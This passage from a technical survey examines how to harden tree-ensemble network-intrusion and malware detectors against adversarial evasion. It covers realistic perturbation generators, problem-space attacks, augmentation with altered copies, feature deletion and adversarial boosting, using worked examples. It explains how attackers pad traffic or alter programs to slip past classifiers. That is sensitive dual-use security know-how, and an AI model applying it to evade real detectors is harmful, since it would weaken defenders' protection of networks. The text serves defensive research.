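| Packets per second | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Outgoing ÷ incoming bytes | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The attacker changed two features, but seven of the nine values differ. Without the update, the record would still show 80 bytes per second over 40 seconds, which implies 3,200 bytes instead of 928. A forest trained on such copies could learn to recognise them by this mismatch, which real altered traffic would not have.

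Some copies are still impossible after the derived features are updated. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that packets have a minimum size, so sending more of them always changes the byte count. Two of the 15 groups, which account for 108 of the 810 datasets, break this rule because they add packets without adding bytes. At step 9, the example flow would have 108 packets but still only 800 bytes, or 7.4 bytes per packet, although an IPv4 header alone takes at least 20. Neither feature is derived from the other, because the number of packets sets only a lower limit on the number of bytes, and the generator ignores that limit.

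### Learning the limits from data

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) takes the limits from the training data instead of writing increments by hand. Its Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) analyzes each attack class separately and alters that class's examples with two kinds of pattern.

The interval pattern is for numerical features. It has five steps:

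1. Record the lowest value m and the highest value M of the feature in the class.
2. Decide at random whether to alter the feature in this example.
3. Draw a random ratio ε, by default between 0.1 and 0.3, and calculate P = (M − m) × ε.
4. Add P to the original value or subtract it, at random. A value already at the minimum always goes up, and one at the maximum always goes down.
5. If the result is below m or above M, replace it with that limit.

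Suppose the flows in a class last between 10 and 110 seconds. With a ratio of 0.2, P is 20 seconds. A 40-second flow becomes 20 or 60 seconds long. A 100-second flow becomes 80 or 110 seconds long, since the upper limit caps the increase.

The size of the change depends on the range of the whole class, so outliers have a large effect. If a single flow in the class lasted 1,010 seconds, the same ratio would give a P of 200, and the 40-second flow could become a 240-second one. The pattern also both adds and subtracts, so it doesn't limit a feature to changes in one direction.

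The combination pattern is for categorical features whose values must be consistent with each other. It records which sets of values occur together in the class and replaces the current set with another recorded one. If the user locks some features, the pattern keeps their values and picks only sets that occur with them. For enterprise traffic, Vitorino and colleagues locked the port and the protocol, because changing either could turn the flow into a different attack.

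In one example, A2PM altered a flow from a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target. It replaced the connection state and history with another pair already present in that class and left the protocol as TCP. JSMA and OnePixel, two attacks from image classification that change only a few features, both gave the flow two connection states at once, and JSMA also gave it two protocols. The data has a separate column for each category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest, so an attack that treats the columns as unrelated numbers can put nonzero values in two of them.

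The enterprise example was a Slowloris flow. The table gives the main changes, with times converted to seconds.

| Feature | Original | A2PM | JSMA | OnePixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.03 s | 119.05 s | 109.03 s | 109.03 s |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.37 s | 13.6 s | 13.6 s |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 | 0.0824 | 0.0825 |
| Connection flags | PSH | PSH | PSH and FIN | PSH and RST |
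| Destination port | 80 | 80 | 80 and 88 | 80 |

The JSMA record is impossible because a flow can't have two destination ports. The OnePixel record fails because the RST flag ends a connection, and Slowloris depends on keeping the connection open.

Vitorino and colleagues present the A2PM record as valid traffic, but its numbers are also inconsistent. The original flow is consistent: 109.03 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second is 9 packets, and the 8 gaps between them average 13.6 seconds. The altered flow lasts 119.05 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, which is about 5 packets, so the 4 gaps between them would have to average nearly 30 seconds rather than the 19.37 in the record.

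The error probably occurred because the researchers applied the interval pattern to all the numerical features in this dataset, including duration, mean gap and packet rate. They describe the pattern as suited to numerical features that do not depend on each other. They could have avoided the error by recalculating the packet rate and mean gap from the duration and packet count, as the botnet generator does with its derived features.

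### Altering the real object

All of these generators edit a feature vector, the row of numbers that the model receives. A real attacker has to change the traffic or the file that the numbers describe. Pierazzi and colleagues call these two settings the feature space and the problem space.

The feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector φ(z). For software and many other objects, φ has no inverse, because several different programs may have the same vector and some vectors match no working program. An attacker who has calculated the ideal altered vector may therefore be unable to build anything that produces it.

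Changes to a real object also have by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If the intended change is δ, the real object ends up at x + δ + η, where η contains the unintended changes. A malware author who wants a program to contain a particular system call may have to insert working code around it, which brings in other calls. Adding a thousand bytes of padding to network traffic may require extra packets, which the receiver will acknowledge, adding to the incoming traffic.

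Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone who designs an attack on real objects has to specify:

- the changes that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- the behaviour that must stay the same, and the tests that check it
- how convincing the result must look to a human analyst
- the processing that it must survive before it reaches the model

The last requirement has no equivalent in a list of feature constraints. For example, an attacker might add unused code to a program to produce exactly the right feature vector, but the defender's software might remove that code before calculating the features.

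The researchers showed that such attacks are practical by transplanting code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded the well-known malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Both detectors are linear models, so the result does not measure how well a tree ensemble would resist such attacks.

The network studies make a weaker claim. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* calls its alterations a stress test and does not claim that editing a real packet trace could produce each of them.

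### Training on impossible examples

Altering real objects to make adversarial examples is slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed an average of 45.3 seconds to produce one altered Windows program with AIMED, an attack that edits the file itself and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. PGD, a standard gradient attack on feature vectors, took 0.002 seconds per example. At those rates, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. The slower method would be unnecessary if the faster one's examples gave the same protection.

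Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in three domains. In each, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with realistic examples. The table gives the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Domain and data | Model | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
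| Text: film reviews | DistilBERT | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text: offensive tweets | DistilBERT | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text: news topics | DistilBERT | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet: Neris | neural network | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | neural network | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | neural network | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | random forest | 76.25 | 75.35–76.83 | 95.24 |

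For text, the unrealistic examples contained misspelled words and the realistic ones contained synonyms. Training on misspellings helped DistilBERT, a small language model, but training on synonyms helped more.

For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples came from PGD and the realistic ones from FENCE, an attack that updates related features together. None of the PGD examples satisfied the researchers' constraints and all of the FENCE examples did, yet training on either kind gave complete protection against FENCE. Training on the FENCE examples reduced performance on clean data more. On the Virut data, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks malicious flows above benign ones, fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after training with PGD and to 71.91% after training with FENCE.

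The malware detector was the only tree ensemble, a random forest of 100 trees with 24,222 features. Training on three kinds of unrealistic example made almost no difference to its accuracy under attack, while training on AIMED examples raised it by 19 percentage points. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not help either. One of the three kinds, from a method called MoEvA2, satisfied every constraint the researchers had written down. Its failure shows that a vector can satisfy all of a defender's constraints and still be a poor substitute for a real altered program.

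Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely the two kinds of example resemble each other. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic but 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443.

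The attacks also moved the malware examples by very different distances. The researchers divided the distance each example moved by the distance from the original to the nearest benign program. This ratio averaged 42.26 for AIMED and at most 0.02 for the unrealistic attacks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. The unrealistic examples may have failed because they broke the rules of real programs, moved in the wrong direction, or hardly moved at all. The forest trained on AIMED examples was also tested against AIMED, which is the most favourable case for it.

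Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, warn that a model will learn distorted characteristics from impossible examples and may perform worse on normal data. They did not test this, and the malware experiment does not support it. The forest's clean accuracy was 90.60% before training on unrealistic examples and between 90.60% and 90.71% afterwards. Much larger impossible changes might still harm the model.

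The more recent *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* trained XGBoost on copies of phishing data altered by Square Attack, which doubled the model's Robustness Index under the same attack. But in both the training copies and the test examples, the attack altered features without regard to the relations between them, so the improvement may not carry over to real web addresses.

On this evidence, a defender cannot assume that training a tree ensemble on impossible examples will protect it against realistic attacks. The method is easy enough to try, provided that the defender tests the model against such attacks. If a small number of impossible examples has no effect, generating more is unlikely to help.

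### Deleting the modifiable features

A defender could avoid generating copies altogether by removing every feature that the attacker can change. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, tried this on botnet detectors by removing duration, bytes and packets. The attack then had no effect because the models no longer used any feature that it altered, but the researchers judged the detectors' performance on unaltered traffic to be well below an acceptable level. They suggest that removing only the features with little influence on the decision would reduce performance less, but would still leave some attacks open.

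The later study by Apruzzese and colleagues measured how much worse random forests performed on unaltered traffic without the four modifiable features.

| | All features | Without the four modifiable features |
|---|---|---|
| F1-score | 0.9729 | 0.8728 |
| Precision | 0.9774 | 0.8497 |
| Recall | 0.9684 | 0.8974 |

For every 1,000 malicious flows, these averages imply about 103 missed flows instead of 32 and about 159 false alarms instead of 22. Adversarial retraining in the same study barely changed recall on unaltered traffic but stopped only half of the altered flows.

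The removal may have been incomplete, because the researchers list only the four modifiable features as removed and do not mention the five derived ones. If those stayed in the model, padding would still change the total bytes and the bytes per packet. A defender who wants a guarantee has to delete the derived features too, which would probably reduce performance further.

Deletion also treats a feature as worthless even if an attacker can only increase it slightly or with great difficulty. Some methods of training trees instead assign each feature a value for how hard it is for an attacker to change.

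### When the list is wrong

Both augmentation and deletion depend on the defender's list of modifiable features. Suppose malicious flows receive about 100 bytes in reply and benign flows about 900, and no other feature separates the two classes as well. A tree will then split on incoming bytes. That split is safe if the attacker cannot influence the replies, but an attacker who runs the server that sends them can easily defeat it.

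If the attacker does run the server but the defender lists incoming bytes as fixed, every altered copy still has 100 incoming bytes, and the retrained tree can keep its split on that feature. The attacker can then evade the tree by padding the replies to 900 bytes. A robustness test based on the same list would miss the problem, because the simulated attacker would not change incoming bytes.

If the defender wrongly lists incoming bytes as modifiable when the attacker cannot influence the replies, some copies will have the label "malicious" but 900 incoming bytes, which places them among the benign flows. The tree then loses a good feature for no benefit and may start to flag benign traffic. A test based on this list would also make the original model look more vulnerable than it is.

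*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, warns that incomplete or poorly specified constraints on each feature can let invalid examples through or rule out too many possible attacks. It found 14 studies in which researchers wrote the constraints by hand from domain knowledge.

Limits learned from data can be too tight, because an attacker can go outside the ranges the defender has recorded. A2PM keeps each feature within the range already recorded for its class. In the toy tree, the botnet flows have 290 to 320 bytes and the threshold is 350. Every A2PM copy would also have between 290 and 320 bytes, so adding the copies would not move the threshold, and an attacker could still get the 320-byte flow past it with 31 bytes of padding. With many features, the copies can still contain new combinations of familiar values, and these were enough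 to lower a random forest's accuracy on malicious flows by about 33 percentage points in a single round.

Limits that are too loose create wrong labels. If a generator's limits did not include the server's 30-second timeout, it could produce many Slowloris flows with gaps of 32 seconds and label them all malicious. Those flows would be harmless, so a model would be correct to label similar traffic benign.

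A defender who is unsure whether an attacker can change a feature can run the robustness test twice, once with the feature fixed and once with it free to change. If recall on the altered flows is about the same in both runs, how the defender classifies the feature hardly matters for that model and attack. If recall drops sharply when the feature is free, the defender needs to find out whether a real attacker could change it before deciding which copies to add.

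## How added examples move the splits in a tree

Augmentation leaves the training algorithm unchanged. The added copies affect a tree only by counting as extra malicious examples when the algorithm compares possible splits, so their effect on robustness and clean performance depends on where they lie relative to the benign data.

### The worst-case objective

Ideally, a defender would choose the model f that minimises

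Σᵢ max L(f(x′), yᵢ), with the maximum taken over all x′ in S(xᵢ)

xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its true label and L is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. S(xᵢ) is the set of versions of xᵢ that the attacker could produce, including xᵢ itself. If xᵢ is benign, the set contains only xᵢ. With this objective, a malicious flow xᵢ counts as detected only if the model detects every version in S(xᵢ).

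Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, credit this form of the problem to work on neural networks by Madry and colleagues in 2018. They explain that solving it exactly is impractical for trees, even for one split, because an example close enough to a threshold can end up on either side of it. With 20 such examples there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements, and the algorithm would have to find the worst one for every threshold on every feature. Their method approximates the worst case when it scores each split and adds no examples.

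### The one-off procedure

One-off augmentation replaces the maximum with a sum over a few chosen alterations δ₁, …, δₖ:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σᵢ Σₖ L(f(xᵢ + δₖ), yᵢ), where the second part covers only malicious examples

The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside the validation and test data. If the defender made the copies first, a flow could end up in the training data and its near-identical copy in the test data, which would inflate the results.
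2. Choose the alterations, either from a fixed list or by attacking a first model.
3. Apply each alteration to each malicious training example (or to a sample of them), recalculate the derived features and discard impossible results.
4. Add the copies, labelled malicious, to the training data and train the final ensemble once.
5. Measure clean performance on the unaltered test data, and recall on altered test flows. Include alterations of sizes that the copies did not have.

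The approximation is optimistic in two ways. The chosen copies may not include the attacker's best alteration, so a model can classify all of them correctly and still be easy to evade. The sum also understates the damage from a single miss. If a model detects a flow and nine of its ten copies, it is wrong on only one example in eleven, but an attacker who finds the missed alteration can use it to evade the model every time.

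### Copies that move a threshold

Suppose four malicious flows send 105, 110, 120 and 130 bytes, and four benign flows send 200, 210, 220 and 230. The attacker can add bytes but not remove them. A tree trained on these flows splits at 165 bytes, midway between 130 and 200. If the attacker adds 64 bytes to each malicious flow, the flows grow to 169, 174, 184 and 194 bytes, and all four evade the tree.

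Now add those four altered flows to the training data, which then contain eight malicious and four benign flows. At the old threshold of 165, the left group contains the four original malicious flows and has a Gini impurity of 0. The right group contains four copies and four benign flows, so its impurity is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The average impurity, weighted by group size, is (4/12) × 0 + (8/12) × 0.5 = 0.333. A threshold of 197, midway between 194 and 200, separates the classes completely, so its average impurity is 0 and the algorithm selects it.

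The new tree catches all the original and altered malicious flows and still labels every benign flow correctly. It also catches malicious flows with smaller additions, because adding up to 64 bytes never brings one above 194 bytes. But adding 128 bytes produces flows of 233, 238, 248 and 258 bytes, which still evade it.

### Copies that leave a gap

The defender might instead train on only the original flows and the +128 copies. The benign flows then lie between two groups of malicious ones. Splitting at either 165 or 231.5 bytes gives an average impurity of 0.333, and the tree uses both thresholds, at different levels. It labels flows of up to 165 bytes malicious, flows of 166 to 231 bytes benign, and larger flows malicious.

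This tree makes no mistakes on its training data, but every +64 flow falls in the benign band. Any addition from 61 to 101 bytes lets all four malicious flows evade detection, so the tree's worst-case recall is zero against an attacker who can add up to 128 bytes.

The table shows how many of the four altered flows evade each tree.

| Copies in the training data | Thresholds | +64 | +90 | +128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
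| None | 165 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| +64 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| +128 | 165 and 231.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| +64 and +128 | 197 and 231.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The midpoint rule explains the pattern. With a single feature, a fully grown tree labels the space between two malicious examples malicious unless benign examples lie between them. If they do, the band labeled benign extends halfway to the nearest malicious example on each side. Gaps therefore open only around benign data, and placing malicious copies closer to that data narrows the gaps.

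Adding copies of both sizes closes the unnecessary part of the gap, between 166 and 197 bytes. The rest of the gap contains the benign flows, so the defender cannot close it without causing false alarms.

### Copies that overlap benign traffic

Adding 90 bytes produces flows of 195, 200, 210 and 220 bytes. The last three have exactly the same values as benign flows, so no threshold on bytes can separate them. If the defender adds these copies, the best single thresholds compare as follows:

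| Threshold | +90 flows missed | False alarms | Average Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 205 | 2 | 1 | 0.343 |
| 215 | 1 | 2 | 0.370 |
| 225 | 0 | 3 | 0.364 |

Each threshold gives three errors. The algorithm picks 197.5 because it has the lowest impurity, so the misses remain. Further splits can separate the benign flow of 230 bytes but leave one malicious and one benign example at each of 200, 210 and 220. If the defender added every copy twice, malicious examples would outnumber benign ones at those three values. A fully grown tree would then catch all the +90 flows but also flag three of the four benign flows.

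The conflict may disappear if the tree has another feature. Suppose three of the malicious flows receive 2 packets in reply, while the 105-byte flow and all the benign flows receive 8. Suppose also that the attacker cannot influence the replies. Before augmentation, a split on reply packets has an average impurity of 0.2 and the split on bytes has an impurity of 0, so the tree splits on bytes. Adding the +90 copies raises the impurity of the best split on bytes to 0.286, but that of the split on reply packets only to 0.222, so the tree now splits on reply packets first.

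Only the 105-byte flow and its 195-byte copy remain mixed with the benign flows, and a second split at 197.5 bytes separates the two from the benign flows. The tree then makes no errors on the training data. It also detects the other three malicious flows however much padding they carry. Augmentation can therefore make a tree rely less on features the attacker controls, as well as move its thresholds.

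### When augmentation is free

In the byte-only example, the largest malicious flow has 130 bytes and the smallest benign one has 200. The defender can therefore protect against additions of up to 69 bytes without misclassifying any training flow. An addition of 70 bytes would make the largest malicious flow the same size as the smallest benign one.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) covers the more general case where examples of either class can move a distance r in any direction. A classifier can be both correct and robust on two examples with different labels only if they are at least 2r apart. The padding example needs only half that separation because the benign flows do not move.

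With many features, the distance between classes depends on the whole flow, so an overlap in bytes is harmless if fixed features still separate them. Augmentation can therefore help catch altered malicious flows without adding false alarms when some usable combination of features separates those flows from benign traffic. Where no combination does, the defender has to choose between missed attacks and false alarms.

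A tree that classifies its training data correctly can still misclassify new traffic. The +64 copies moved the threshold from 35 bytes below the smallest benign flow to 3 bytes below it. The original tree would have labeled a new benign flow of 190 bytes correctly, but the retrained tree flags it as malicious. At the other end of the size range, the +128 copies make the tree label every flow above 231.5 bytes malicious, including a harmless upload of 300 bytes. The training data contain no benign flows of that size, so this error appears only when such traffic arrives.

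### Evidence of gaps in trained models

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports a result similar to the +128 case. Its training copies came from Square Attack at the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On the phishing data, the random forest's Robustness Index under the same attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720 after augmentation. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that training on copies altered this much shifted the boundary in ways that made the forest less robust to moderate alterations. They recommend a smaller training budget for models that are already fairly robust.

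The explanation is plausible, since Square Attack tends to push features to the edge of the budget and leaves the space in between unsampled. But the decrease comes from a single run on 300 test examples. The same recipe raised the forest's index on the UNSW-NB15 traffic from 0.184 to 0.340, so large copies do not always lower the index.

Researchers have seen a related failure in neural networks trained on examples altered in one large step. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes models that withstand the largest alteration but not smaller ones. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a new decision boundary may form around the altered points. The tree does something similar with its +128 copies, although it is trained very differently.

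Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, looked for abrupt label changes in boosted trees. They define a glitch as a place where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump one way and then back again. In an XGBoost model that predicts breast cancer, they raised a measure of how irregular the cell outlines are and held everything else fixed:

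| Feature value | Predicted score for malignancy |
|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the label changes from malignant to benign and back. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, so narrow bands with the wrong label occur in real ensembles. They state that a glitch requires thresholds in two different trees, but in the +128 example two thresholds in one tree are enough.

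Their study does not show that augmentation causes glitches, because they did not test models trained on altered copies. They suspect that most glitches come from regions with little training data, but have not tested this either. If they are right, well-placed copies might remove some glitches by filling those regions.

### Size and number of copies

Added copies can leave gaps if they are changed too much, and they hardly move the boundary if they are changed too little. An attack that searches for the closest misclassified input would turn all four malicious flows in the example into flows of 166 bytes, just past the threshold. Training on those copies moves the threshold to 183, midway between 166 and 200, so two of the four +64 flows still evade detection. The defender could then attack the new tree and retrain. This is the idea behind generating new examples during training.

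This may partly explain Yang and colleagues' modest results. They attacked each training example once, added the adversarial examples that lay within 0.3 of the originals (with features scaled from 0 to 1) and retrained. They then measured the average distance to the closest adversarial example their attack could find, and divided the distance after retraining by the distance before. A ratio above 1 means the retrained model was harder to evade.

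| Model | Range of ratios over nine datasets | Datasets with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.85–2.36 | 6 |
| Random forest | 0.87–1.19 | 6 |

For forests, even the best improvement was only 19%, and three of the nine became slightly easier to evade.

More copies per example leave fewer gaps, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a generator adds to each of ten features an amount drawn independently and uniformly between zero and the full budget. An attacker can choose large increases in all ten, but the chance that a random copy has all ten in the top quarter of the range is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million.

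Random copies have had mixed results. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) trained forests on data with uniform random noise. They measured adversarial accuracy, the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly under every alteration within a budget. The figures are medians over seven runs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary forest | Clean accuracy, noisy copies | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary forest | Adversarial accuracy, noisy copies |
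|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| German credit | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

On the credit data, noise improved clean accuracy but made the forest much easier to evade, so a defender who looked only at clean accuracy would have preferred the less robust model.

Gerlach and colleagues also tune the size of the alterations used in training separately from the size of the attack they want to withstand. For augmentation, this means training with several alteration sizes and testing each resulting model against the whole range of attack sizes. A defender who trains and tests only at +128 would miss the gap at +64.

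### Tree depth

A tree needs enough depth to fit the copies. In the example, the +64 copies require one split, but the +128 copies require two in succession. A tree limited to one split would leave four malicious and four benign flows in the same leaf. In boosting, a second tree can add the missing threshold.

Extra depth also lets a tree isolate individual copies without learning anything about the space around them. A minimum leaf size gives less protection against this after augmentation. The forests of Vitorino and colleagues, for instance, require at least two examples in each leaf, so an unusual malicious flow cannot have a leaf to itself, but it can share one with a similar copy. This is an inference from the rule, and the experiment did not test it.

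Deeper trees can be more fragile even when trained without augmentation. Gerlach and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions could be overturned. On three of the four datasets they plotted, that budget shrank as the maximum depth rose from 3 to 9. Adding more trees made little difference beyond a certain point.

However, making the trees shallower is not a sufficient defence. On handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary boosted trees were much less robust at every depth they tested than trees trained with their worst-case split scores. On some datasets, the robust trees needed one or two more levels than ordinary trees to reach similar accuracy. Trees trained on augmented data may also need extra depth, so the defender should tune depth again after adding the copies.

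### Class balance

Copying only malicious examples increases their share of the training data. The figures below use the class counts that Vitorino and colleagues report and assume one copy per malicious flow.

| Dataset | Malicious share before | Malicious share after |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 23.4% | 37.9% |
| HIKARI | 5.8% | 11.1% |

Adding malicious examples can change predictions even if they are exact copies of the originals. A leaf with 40 malicious and 60 benign examples predicts a 40% chance of an attack, so the tree labels flows there benign. Duplicating the malicious examples gives 80 against 60, or 57%, and the label changes to malicious. Doubling the malicious examples has the same effect on a fixed leaf as lowering the cut-off from the default 50% to one third. Recall and the false positive rate should both rise.

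Some of an apparent gain in robustness may come from the model flagging more traffic as malicious. A model that labels everything malicious has perfect recall on altered flows. Gerlach and colleagues warn of the same problem in their setting, where a model can look robust because it mostly predicts the majority class.

In the CICIDS2017 forest, by contrast, both clean recall and the false positive rate fell after augmentation. Extra malicious weight alone would not do that, so the copies may have changed the splits in other ways, or the retuned settings may have differed. Vitorino and colleagues also describe the altered training set as the same size as the original. If they duplicated the benign flows too, the class balance did not change.

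A defender can separate the two effects by training a third model on unaltered duplicates of the malicious flows. If that model detects as many altered flows as the augmented model, the improvement comes from the class balance. The defender can also give benign examples more weight so that each class keeps its original share of the total weight.

### Copies in a random forest

When a random forest samples the training set for each tree, it treats an example and its copy as unrelated rows. The probabilities below are for sampling with replacement from a large dataset, where each tree draws as many rows as the dataset contains.

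| Rows in a tree's training set | Share of trees |
|---|---|
| Both the example and its copy | 40% |
| Only the example | 23% |
| Only the copy | 23% |
| Neither | 14% |

A given copy is therefore in the training data of about 63% of the trees, which can be enough for a majority vote. In the byte example, the threshold of 197 depends on the copy with 194 bytes. A tree without that copy usually splits at 192 and misses the 194-byte flow, but most trees have the copy and detect the flow. With three copies of the same example at different sizes, about 95% of trees would receive at least one, but each size would still be missing from 37%.

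Random feature selection weakens the effect further. The forests of Vitorino and colleagues consider 4 of 24 features at each node, so any one feature is available at only a sixth of the nodes. Where an altered feature is unavailable, the tree has to split on another feature. If the copy matches the original on all the available features, it acts as a duplicate and only adds weight to the malicious class.

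Copies also distort the out-of-bag estimate, a common shortcut that tests each tree on the examples missing from its training set. A training set that lacks a flow still contains that flow's copy about 63% of the time. The tree is then tested on a near-duplicate of a training example, so the estimate is likely to be too favourable.

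## Generating new examples at every boosting round

If a developer generates adversarial examples only once, by attacking one model, the model retrained on them may have new weaknesses that those examples don't cover. Gradient boosting builds its ensemble one tree at a time, so the developer can generate new examples by attacking the unfinished ensemble before adding each tree, as Kantchelian and colleagues do in adversarial boosting.

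### The procedure

Let y be an example's true label, +1 or −1, and f(x) the ensemble's score. The product y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the label is correct and larger when the model is more confident. Each round has four steps:

1. For every original training example x, search for the altered version x* with the smallest margin y·f(x*) that differs from x in at most B features.
2. Add every x* to the original training set with the same label as x. This doubles the size of the set.
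3. Fit the next tree to the current errors on the combined set and add it to the ensemble.
4. Discard the altered examples and return to step 1.

The search starts from the original example each time, so alterations never build up beyond the budget. It looks for the smallest margin rather than the smallest change that flips the label. The model may still classify the result correctly, in which case it is just the hardest version the search found. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked both classes, whereas a developer of a security detector would normally attack only the malicious examples.

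Suppose four malicious flows have few bytes and short durations, and four benign flows have many bytes and long durations. The first tree splits on bytes. The ensemble now gives flows with few bytes a 0.8 probability of being malicious, and flows with many bytes a 0.2 probability. An attacker who can change one feature adds bytes to the malicious flows.

| Examples | Bytes | Duration | Predicted probability | Target for the next tree |
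|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious flows | few | short | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 padded copies | many | short | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 benign flows | many | long | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the next tree has one split, a split on duration leaves a total squared error of 8 × 0.3² = 0.72 and a split on bytes leaves 8 × 0.5² = 2, so the algorithm picks duration. Without the copies, both splits would fit the targets perfectly, and the second tree might use bytes again. The algorithm discards the copies after this round but keeps the duration tree in the ensemble.

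### Why fresh examples help

Each new tree changes which alterations to an input cause a misclassification. Cascioli and colleagues found that attacks on a fixed ensemble tend to change the same small set of features, so a developer who keeps attacking the first model will mostly collect more examples of the same weakness. Attacking the updated ensemble can reveal a different weakness.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) shows that training on a fixed set of adversarial examples can give little protection once the attacker adapts. The experiment used generators, neural networks that learn to alter malware so that a detector labels it benign. After retraining on one generator's output, a random forest detected 100% of those examples. The attacker then retrained the generator against the new forest, which detected only 0.29% of the new examples. When the attacker did the same with two other generators, the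 detection rates were 16.96% and 100%, so the value of fresh examples depends heavily on the attack.

Generating new examples at every round still does not guarantee robustness. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) point out in *TREANT* that adversarial boosting, like one-off augmentation, minimises the average error rather than the worst-case error.

### The cost

Searching for adversarial examples takes the most computation. With 1,000 rounds, the developer attacks every training example 1,000 times, and the ensemble gains a tree each round. Each step of the search evaluates no trees in the first round and 999 in the last, which adds up to 499,500 tree evaluations over all rounds. Attacking a finished ensemble of 1,000 trees once would take 1,000 evaluations per step, so adversarial boosting needs about 500 times as much computation for the search.

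This rules out exact attacks on all but small problems. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST test, the exact method took 375 seconds per image. At that speed, the 11.9 million searches in the experiment below would take about 141 years if run one after another. Kantchelian and colleagues instead used symbolic prediction, their fast approximate method. Memory is less of a problem because the developer stores only one round's examples at a time.

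### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kantchelian and colleagues tested adversarial boosting on the 2s and 6s in MNIST, using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. Each image has 784 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The attack could change up to 28 pixels by any amount. They chose 28, the width of the image, because changing so few pixels cannot make a 2 look like a 6 to a person.

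Across 1,000 rounds, the search generated more than 11 million altered images, but no tree was trained on more than 24,000 images. Getting an acceptable error rate required increasing the maximum tree depth from 4 to 6.

| | Original boosted trees | Hardened boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Test error | 0.25% | 0.20% |
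| Approximate number of test images misclassified | 5 | 4 |

The test errors differ by only one image, so the result supports "no visible loss of accuracy" but not an improvement. The hardened model also had deeper trees and a lower learning rate. Without an ordinary model trained with those settings, we cannot tell whether adversarial boosting alone would have raised or lowered the error. The hardened model could also be four times as large, because a tree of depth 6 can have 64 leaves, compared with 16 at depth 4.

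The researchers then measured how much they had to alter 100 test images to change each model's prediction. By number of changed pixels (L0), the hardened trees were more robust than all seven other models, including a support vector machine that had previously been the hardest to evade. *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a Berkeley thesis that presents the method, describes the hardened trees as five times less susceptible to evasion than regular tree ensembles. This figure presumably refers to L0, because the hardened trees were easier to evade than regular ones under the other measures.

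Evading the hardened trees took significantly smaller changes under L1, L2 and L-infinity than evading the original boosted trees, which were already among the least robust models compared.

### Why resisting a few large changes is not enough

An attacker with an L0 budget can set a pixel to any value, so the original value's distance from a threshold doesn't matter. The defence must ensure that no small group of pixels can decide the label, which it can do by spreading the decision over more pixels, even if each one is very close to its threshold.

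One invented model uses a single pixel, whose value is 0.5 away from the threshold. A second invented model takes a majority vote over five pixels, each 0.05 away from its threshold, so an attacker has to move three of them across their thresholds.

| Smallest change that evades the model | One pixel | Vote of five pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
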